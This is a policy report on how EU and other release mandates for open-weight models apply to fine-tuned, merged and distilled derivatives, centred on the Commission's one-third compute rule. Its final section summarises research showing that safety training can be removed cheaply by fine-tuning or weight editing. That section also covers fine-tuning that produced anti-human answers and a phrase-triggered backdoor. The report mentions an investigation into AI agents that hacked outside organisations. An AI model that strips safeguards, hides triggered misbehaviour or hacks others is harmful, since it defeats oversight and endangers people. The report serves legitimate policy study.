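# How rules on releasing open-weight AI models apply to fine-tuned versions, merged models and small publishers

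## How open models are changed and republished

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Several laws and proposals contain release mandates, which require whoever publishes a powerful open-weight model to take steps such as testing it beforehand, documenting it, adding safeguards, notifying an authority or waiting. These mandates most obviously apply to the company that trained the model, when it puts the files online. Other people then train the model further, blend it with other models or compress it, and upload the results under new names. Anyone drafting a release mandate has to decide whether it covers those later versions and, if it does, who must comply.

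### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model is a neural network, a very long sequence of multiplications and additions that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. They start out random, and during training a computer adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of tokens (mostly words or parts of words), until the predictions become good. The finished model is a set of files containing billions of numbers and a short description of how they fit together, so anyone who has the files has the model.

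A developer that keeps a model's files and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. It gives up those powers when it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People usually download the weights from a model hub, a site for sharing models, the largest of which is Hugging Face. They can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't observe them, and change any of the weights. Taking the original down later doesn't remove the copies. The developer also can't make its safeguards permanent, because the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests adjusted these same weights, and further training can cheaply undo it.

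### Ways of making a new model from an old one

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than it was first trained on. A hospital might fine-tune a model on a few thousand discharge letters so that the model writes new ones in the same format. The model the hospital starts with is the base model, whoever trained it is the original developer, and the hospital is a downstream modifier.

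Many people fine-tune a model by training a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the output of each layer, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Suppose one layer is a square grid of weights, W, with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million numbers. The modifier freezes W and trains two thin grids, B (16,384 by 16) and A (16 by 16,384), and the layer then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W. The modifier can upload just those, and users add them to their own copy of the base model. A law about publishing models is hard to apply here because the published file does not work by itself.

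Continued pre-training continues the developer's original training, with the model still learning to predict the next token in huge volumes of general text. Companies use it to teach a model a new language or a field such as law. There is no sharp line between it and fine-tuning, which differs in how much data it uses and how general that data is.

A merge needs little or no training. The simplest kind is a weighted average of two models: merged weights = α × (first model) + (1 − α) × (second model), where α is between 0 and 1. Averaging tends to work when both models descend from the same base, because weights in the same position then have similar functions. Quantisation, which is simpler still, stores each weight with fewer digits, so a model of 400 billion parameters shrinks from about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 200 at 4 bits. The smaller model runs on cheaper hardware,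 and its behaviour usually changes only a little.

Models made in any of these ways are derivatives because they alter or combine existing weights. In distillation, a developer instead trains a new model, of any size or design, on the outputs of another, so the new model contains none of the old one's weights. Researchers have developed ways to recognise a model's ancestry from its weights even after fine-tuning, merging or quantisation, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on one such method, but a distilled model has no inherited weights to recognise. Distillation does not require open weights, since a developer can collect outputs from a paid service, though with open weights there is no supplier who might object.

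### Measuring the size of a change

The usual yardstick for a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations. Some models run only part of the network for each token, so only their active parameters count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. With an adapter, the frozen weights need no adjusting, so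 the six falls to about four.

Suppose that a developer publishes a base model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 50 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4×10^11) × (5×10^13), or 1.2×10^26 FLOP. This is well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Four hypothetical publishers start from this model, and each publishes the result.

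| Releaser | What they do | Compute they add | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | Fine-tunes the model on 20 million tokens | 4.8×10^19 FLOP | 0.00004% |
| The hobbyist | Merges two of the model's derivatives | About 10^12 FLOP | Practically zero |
| The company | Continues training on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | 30% |
| The rival | Distils it into a model of 20 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens | 6×10^23 FLOP | 0.5% |

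The company's modification falls just under the threshold in the European Union's one-third guideline, which says a modifier generally takes on an original developer's duties once the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The rival's figure depends on whether it includes the compute used to generate the 5 trillion tokens. If the big model generated all of them, at about two operations per parameter per token, that took about 4×10^24 FLOP, more than six times what the rival used for training.

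For small training runs, compute is a poor guide to consequences. The student's run is 2.5 million times smaller than the original one. Yet *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that a downstream developer could override the training that makes a model refuse requests about chemical weapons. That kind of fine-tuning can take very little compute.

### How many derivatives there are

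In mid-2026 Hugging Face listed 2,977,069 models. The newest full count of derivatives comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, who collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a recorded parent for 750,495 of them, or 29%. After cleaning, their data contained 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges, with some models in more than one group. Distillation has no category of its own, so a distilled model would normally be listed without a parent.

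The true share of derivatives must be higher, since uploaders need not name a parent model and nobody checks the ones they name. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parentage, a figure *modelDNA* repeats. Some of those models are original work, but how many is unknown.

Counts of derivatives differ even for one well-known family, the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face's report of 14 August 2026 gives 151,448, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also runs its own hub, ModelScope, which may account for some of the gap. The count also depends on the definition used. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the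 Qwen family, but over 200,000 models when it included every model tagged Qwen. If a statute imposed a duty based on the word "derivative", who was breaking the law would depend on which definition applied.

There are far fewer original models than derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding copies repackaged for home computers. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen models, and 70% were based on Chinese models overall. A duty on original developers would therefore apply to a manageable number of firms, but for legislators in the EU or California, most derivatives would be based on models from foreign companies.

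### Who makes them, and how long the chains are

No one has counted the people and groups who modify open models. The closest available data is a breakdown of downloads by type of publisher, which covers original models as well as derivatives. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models published by companies fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share for models published by users with no declared affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. They also describe a new layer of intermediaries that quantise, adapt and repackage other people's models and train no base models themselves. Three of these groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

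People outside the original developer do almost all repackaging. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them. Most uploads, whether repackaged or not, find few users. Hugging Face reported in March that about half of all models had under 200 downloads, while The AI Wire gives 85.6% for August. Five months of growth could not produce that increase, so the models were probably counted differently. By either figure, a duty on every publisher would fall largely on people whose models hardly anyone uses.

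Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. For fine-tuning alone, they found 191,072 links between a parent and a child, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four (shorter chains within a longer one are counted separately). Most lines end early, but some models are nearly 40 generations deep. One tree of ordinary size, which starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. The base model had eighteen direct children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantised, and the other 128 derivatives all descend from just two of them.

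Information is lost along these chains. A parent's model card, the page that documents a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the child has a different licence, usually a less restrictive one, and the change sometimes appears to breach the parent's terms. Someone modifying a model three or four steps down the chain may have no good account of what the original developer tested or what the people in between changed.

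### Who could owe the duty

A release mandate is well suited to a model's first publication, which has a single date and a single developer with a name, an address and a budget. Thousands of people in many countries publish derivatives over the following months or years, and some of them are known only by a username.

One answer is to hold the original developer responsible for what others do with its model. The developer has the money and expertise, and it can prepare before release, for instance by testing how the model behaves after fine-tuning. But it cannot foresee or prevent every change, as Williams and colleagues point out. They also worry that such a duty would push developers to restrict useful modifications. With open-weight models, the only sure way to restrict modification is not to publish the weights.

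The modifier chose to change the model and knows what changed. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and many lack the information about the base model needed to judge the risk. The company in the example could run serious tests. The student probably could not, and the hobbyist may not know what data went into either of the models they merged.

The model hub is a third candidate because it handles every upload and could require paperwork, hold files back or remove them. It would struggle to test them, though. Hugging Face grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million models between January and August 2026, according to The AI Wire, or by more than 2,000 a day. The hub also has no reliable record of which models descend from which, and uploaders who dislike its rules can use another hub. Legislators can also leave modifications outside the mandate and rely on voluntary guidance and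 ordinary liability law, though Williams and colleagues think this may be too weak for the more serious risks.

Rules also need to specify when a duty applies again, whoever carries it. Suppose a law required a 30-day wait before each release, including every new version. The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the growth in Qwen derivatives at roughly 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, between 5,400 and 6,300 Qwen derivatives would be waiting at any moment, many of them only conversions to another file format. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, by Hugging Face's figures, so the wait would use up most of that time. The delays would also add up when each modified model is built on the last. Four successive modifications, enough to produce a tree as deep as Granite's, would wait a total of 120 days.

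If changes to a model never restart the clock, the original developer's test results can become outdated. After the company trains the model on 15 trillion new tokens, those results no longer describe the model it is publishing. A workable rule therefore has to identify the changes that matter, and the criterion it uses determines who is covered. If the criterion is added compute, the company ranks first and the rival a distant second, while the student and the hobbyist are not covered. A criterion based on descent from the original weights covers the hobbyist but not the rival. One based on what the modified model can do, or which requests it will comply with, comes closest to the actual concern, but someone has to evaluate the model before anyone knows whether the duty applies.

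## The European Union's one-third compute rule

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, deals mostly with AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Its fifth chapter covers the models inside those products. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them and reduce their risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

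Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and the duties then fall on the developer who uploaded it, not on the hub. Someone who alters another developer's model is a provider only if the alteration counts as developing a model of their own.

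### What the Act leaves open

Two recitals address modified models. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of a European law, and they guide courts in interpreting it but create no duties. Under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model. Under Recital 109, whoever does so has duties only for the modification, and could meet them by adding the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital specifies how much a model must change to count as new. If they were taken literally, almost everyone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it commercially would be a provider.

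Article 25's rule for those who modify AI covers high-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a distributor that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider and takes on every provider duty. This left the Act without a rule for a firm that retrains the language model inside a recruitment tool.

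### A third of the original compute

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

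Few people could apply that test to their own model, so the Commission added a number as an "indicative criterion":

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The size of the model largely cancels out of this comparison. Training that adjusts all the weights takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. If both training runs work this way, the modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the modifier trains an adapter instead, the multiplier for the new run falls from six to about four, and the threshold rises to about half as many tokens. The Commission wanted model size to have little effect. The same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so any fixed number of operations would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

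The threshold is very high even for small models. One unnamed model in the guidelines' annex has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A modifier would need to train it on 12 trillion tokens to become a provider.

The original compute is often unknown. If modifiers cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

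- for a systemic-risk model, a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22

Above the 10^23 figure, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. These fallbacks apply only when an estimate is impossible. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so usually only the amount of training data is unknown. If the developer has disclosed it, the modifier can use the Commission's formula. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%.

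For any base model above the relevant threshold, the fallback is lower than a third of the compute actually used to train it, so anyone modifying a very large model has a good reason to find out what that amount was.

It is less clear whether the one-third figure alone decides who becomes a provider. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS treats significant change as the test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. On that view, a small modification that greatly increased a model's dangers could still make someone a provider. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. In its guidelines, the Commission also says that a model above the 10^23 threshold might not be general-purpose and that one below it might be,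 but it mentions no such exceptions to the one-third criterion. A modifier well below one-third can probably rely on that criterion, but only a court could make that certain.

### What a modifier who crosses the line must do

If the base model carries no systemic risk, the new provider has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to Recital 109, the documentation need cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and summary need cover only the data used for it. Some of these duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence.

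The modifier has many more duties if the base is a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model too, so its provider gets no exemptions for open licensing. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will, and must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. It can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and other security breaches.

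The final guidelines do not state whether this risk assessment, like the documentation, can be limited to the modification. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, addressed this in its consultation draft of April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It said the modifier should assess the modified model anew, using whatever information about the original was available. That is the only reading that makes much sense, because a company can list the data it added but can't test the added part of a model separately from the rest. The company would have to examine a system that someone else built, perhaps with little documentation.

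### Why the original developer's changes are treated differently

If the original developer, rather than the company, had trained the example model on the extra 15 trillion tokens, the result would not count as a new model. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by others on the developer's behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

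The Commission's reason is that developers repeatedly distil, quantise and merge their own models, with no obvious point at which one model ends and the next begins. Drawing a line between versions would also achieve little, because the developer's duties never lapse. It must keep its documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing and mitigating the risks for as long as the model is in use. A new version doesn't reset any deadlines, but the developer can't rely on old test results indefinitely.

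An outsider has no such continuing duty, so the Commission had to decide when an outsider's duties begin. It argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third line will change systemic risk. If only very large modifications are unforeseeable, the developer of a systemic-risk model should anticipate the small ones, including fine-tuning that takes little compute and removes the model's safeguards. The Commission doesn't draw this conclusion in its section on modifiers, but without it the one-third line has no clear connection to foresight.

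### The four publishers under the rule

The hypothetical base model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train, which puts the one-third line at 4×10^25.

| Publisher | Compute that counts | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 4.8×10^19 FLOP | 4×10^25 | Not a provider |
| The hobbyist | About 10^12 FLOP | 4×10^25 | Not a provider |
| The company, if it knows or can estimate the base compute | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | 4×10^25 | Not a provider |
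| The company, if it cannot | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| The rival | 6×10^23 FLOP | 10^23, for a model of its own | Probably the provider of a new model |

The student's training run is far below the threshold under every version of the rule. Even the fallback threshold is about 70,000 times the compute the student used.

The company's obligations for the same model can depend on whether the original developer discloses how many tokens it used. If the developer does, the company is at 30%, below the one-third threshold, and has no obligations. If the developer doesn't, and the number can't be estimated, the company is almost eleven times over the fallback threshold and must carry out a full assessment of systemic risk.

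Even a good estimate of the original model's training compute may not settle whether the company exceeds the one-third threshold. It does if the original run took less than 1.08×10^26 FLOP, as it would have if the developer had used 45 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion. That 10% error is well within the 30% the Commission allows. A cautious company would train on fewer tokens or prepare to comply.

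When the Commission calculates a merged model's cumulative compute, which determines whether the model carries systemic risk, it includes the compute used to train the original models. By that count, the hobbyist's merge exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But the one-third criterion concerns the compute used for the modification, and the hobbyist's merge took very little. If the original models' training counted as part of the modification, every merge would make its maker a provider, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that few modifications qualify. The hobbyist therefore probably has nothing to report, even though the merged model is far above the systemic-risk threshold.

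The rival is probably best seen as an original developer because its distilled model had its own training run, and at 6×10^23 FLOP the model is large enough to count as general-purpose. The rival would then owe the ordinary duties for the whole model, while the company, which used 60 times as much compute on a far more capable model, would owe none. The guidelines are not quite explicit on this point, because the Commission mentions distillation, alongside quantisation and merging, when it describes how a provider develops a single model, but doesn't address distillation by an outsider. If distillation by an outsider counted as a modification, the rival would be far below the one-third threshold.

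Whether the rival's model carries systemic risk depends on how one counts the training data that the base model generated. The Commission's rules for cumulative compute are these:

- The compute that trained the parent model does not count.
- The compute that generated the training data does count if the data are not publicly accessible, and this includes any output the developer threw away.
- The compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data need not count, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public data.

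Generating 5 trillion tokens took about 4×10^24 FLOP, so the rival's total is 4.6×10^24, under the 10^25 threshold. In the Commission's own example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten. If the rival had been equally selective, generation would have taken 4×10^25 FLOP, putting it well over the threshold. If it published the data it kept, it could argue that its total was only 6×10^23. The guidelines contain no answer to that argument.

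### From the April draft to the July text

The Commission consulted on its draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The draft also had a one-third rule, but it used one third of the legal thresholds, so the cutoffs were the same for every model. The final text kept those fixed cutoffs only as fallbacks.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A model is generally general-purpose above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
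| Line for ordinary duties | About 3×10^21 FLOP | A third of the base model's compute |
| Line for systemic-risk duties, if the base is a systemic-risk model | About 3×10^24 FLOP | A third of the base model's compute |
| Effect of crossing the line | The modifier is presumed to be a provider | An indication that the modifier is a provider |
| The original developer's own later changes | A new model above the same lines | Always the same model |

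*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick, records the modifier threshold as unchanged, but for large models the final threshold is much higher. Fine-tuning the example model on about 1.4 billion tokens would have brought the ordinary duties under the draft, whereas under the final text it takes about 16.7 trillion tokens, or 12,000 times as many. At the performance the guidelines assume for Nvidia's H100 chip, this raises the threshold from roughly 1,900 hours of one chip's time to 22 million. The company, which at 30% is below the final threshold, would have been a systemic-risk provider under the draft regardless of what it knew about the base model.

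Part of the change came from the Commission raising the general-purpose threshold tenfold. It had based the draft's lower figure partly on several models that academic groups and non-profits trained purely for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Commission also dropped a rule that would have added a modifier's compute to the base model's.

In both versions, the Commission defends counting compute mainly on grounds of certainty. Many people have to work out whether they are providers, so the criterion should be easy to check, and training compute combines a model's size and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate. In the draft, the AI Office called compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the best metric available for legal certainty, and judged benchmarks too immature to replace it. The Commission also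 expects a modification above the threshold to have used a lot of new data, which is what the copyright and documentation duties are about.

It also meant the rule to catch very few people. The final text calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because more modifiers will qualify as they use more compute. The original models are few enough to supervise. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be.

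In the draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That assumption is harder to defend, because the fine-tuning that Williams and colleagues warn about would be a counterexample. The final version's section on modifiers omits the assumption but keeps the high threshold.

### Objections to the rule

The most basic objection is that compute measures how much work a modifier did, not what the work achieved. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats a list by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold. Two of them, fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones, are routine for downstream modifiers. Another is to let a model compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. The list concerns thresholds for whole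 models, but it applies more strongly to a rule about modifications, since a modifier starts with a model that already has most of the capability.

The rule is also hard to check from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. The one-third rule depends on two such figures, the modifier's and the original developer's, and the modifier may have no right to see the original developer's. The Commission's summary of the documentation duties lists computational resources in the file for the authorities but not in the file for downstream companies. A developer outside the reach of EU enforcement may have prepared neither file. The simplest fix would be to require every provider to publish its training compute, or at least disclose it to anyone who asks.

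Lawyers have worried more about modifications too small to create a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines make anyone responsible for them. Fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks, and if nobody updates the documentation, part of the Act's purpose is lost. Orrick infers that the duty to update it stays with the original provider, except perhaps where the modifier releases the model under its own name. Because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell providers anything, Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their licences.

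That inference seems doubtful for open-weight models. The Commission counts only work by the provider or on its behalf as part of a model's life, and adds that different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model. It would be strange if Alibaba had to update its paperwork for each of the 150,000 or more derivatives of Qwen, most of which it has never seen. If the exception for a modifier's own name holds, it covers nearly every derivative on a hub, since people upload them under their own usernames. The better reading is that nobody has to document small modifications. The original developer of a systemic-risk model must still anticipate what people will do with it, and that is the only protection the Act's model rules offer against fine-tuning like the student's.

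Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not cover a modifier who stays under the threshold each time but exceeds it over several rounds. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces much of the confusion over modified models to a more basic gap, the lack of a clear definition of an AI model in the guidelines. For instance, a lawyer could reasonably call an adapter a model, part of a model or a piece of software.

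### Enforcement and revisions since

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so for most modifiers they are the rule in practice. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any firm with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million.

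So far the Commission has concentrated on large developers and basic compliance. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, takes them as a sign that the office now expects providers to have checked whether they meet the criteria and to have their documents ready. The first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), came in October with an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. None of the reported cases involves a downstream modifier. The office would struggle to look for many such cases, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan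 (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The one-third rule has not changed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects modified models. Mayer Brown dates the general-purpose guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake. The European Commission's official publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025.

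The fallback is more likely to change than the fraction. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. One proposal would raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The fallback would then rise to 3.3×10^25 FLOP. If the company could not find out how much compute the base model took to train, its own 3.6×10^25 FLOP would still put it just over the fallback.

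## What cheap fine-tuning and merging do to a model

Compute thresholds like the EU's one-third rule rest on the assumption that a modification using little compute changes a model only a little. Researchers have been producing evidence on this since 2023, mostly while studying safety or efficiency rather than law. Williams and colleagues identify two ways a modifier can raise a model's risk, weakening its safeguards and improving its capabilities, and point out that either can happen by accident. The assumption fails badly for safeguards, but the evidence on capabilities is more mixed because some of the largest gains come from training runs that aren't small.

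### Losing safety training

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, using very little data compared with the trillions of tokens that came before. In October 2023, several groups showed that a little more training can undo these refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and counted the fully harmful answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of such answers from 0.3% to 50% for Llama 2 and from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 examples, Llama 2 reached 80%. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

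Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from about 5% to over 30% on the same data. Both models still refused most harmful requests. But this finding is harder for lawmakers to deal with than the other one, because a person who fine-tunes a model to be a better assistant has no reason to check whether it has become less safe.

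The result held for models from several developers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 harmful examples and about an hour on one GPU, the kind of chip used for training, to overcome the safety training of eight open models from five organisations. Fine-tuning also overcame the safety training of the largest Llama 2 model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained an adapter for it on a single GPU for under $200. The model then refused only about 1% of the requests in two standard test sets, and its general abilities were almost unchanged.

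That run falls far below the one-third line. Meta trained Llama 2 70B's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4×10^23 FLOP. At $2 an hour, $200 rents an Nvidia A100 chip for 100 hours. At 40% of its top speed, the chip performs about 4.5×10^19 operations in that time, or roughly 0.005% of the original compute, so a modifier could repeat the run about 6,000 times before reaching a third.

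Costs have fallen since. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov reported removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on one GPU. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues suppressed refusals in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters without further training. They edited the weights directly, with little effect on the models' other abilities. A test based on training compute would count that modification as zero.

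The 2026 models are far more capable, but they don't seem much harder to alter. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), is an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. Spending all of that on renting Nvidia's newer H100 chips at $3 an hour would buy about 6×10^20 operations, still less than 1/5,000 of even the EU's fallback threshold for systemic-risk models.

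### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments above, the models lost behavior that developers had added late in training and only superficially. Work from 2025 found a stranger effect. Training a model on one narrow subject changed how it behaved on unrelated ones.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which the assistant's answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The data included nothing about politics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

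They ran two controls to find the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same flawed code when the user in each exercise had asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was evidently not enough to cause the problem. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned something more general about what kind of assistant gives people flawed code without telling them.

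The effect was weaker in open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model that showed it most clearly, gave such answers about 5% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported much higher rates in small open models fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters, and a larger model showed it after fine-tuning with the smallest possible adapter, whose two grids are each one number wide.

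The 20% figure comes from questions that the researchers had selected, and the rate on a wider set was lower. Giving an unpleasant answer in a chat window is also much less serious than causing damage. Reversing the effect takes little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. But a modifier has to notice the problem first. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

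A release mandate is hard to apply to modified models because the modifier's purpose is a poor guide to the result. If a rule exempted anyone fine-tuning for an innocent use such as programming or medicine, some of the exempted models would still have changed in ways that neither the modifier nor the original developer had looked for.

### Gains in capability

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training. Because the techniques helped with different tasks, the researchers needed a common unit, and they chose the compute-equivalent gain:

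compute-equivalent gain = training compute an unimproved model would need for the same score ÷ training compute actually used

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 60% on a test after an improvement, and a model without the improvement would need 5×10^24 FLOP to match it. The gain is then five. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above five, and some had gains above 20. Where a technique involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. As a share of the original compute, which is what the one-third rule measures, a modifier could add less than 1% and get the benefit of adding 400%.

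In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best. With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion.

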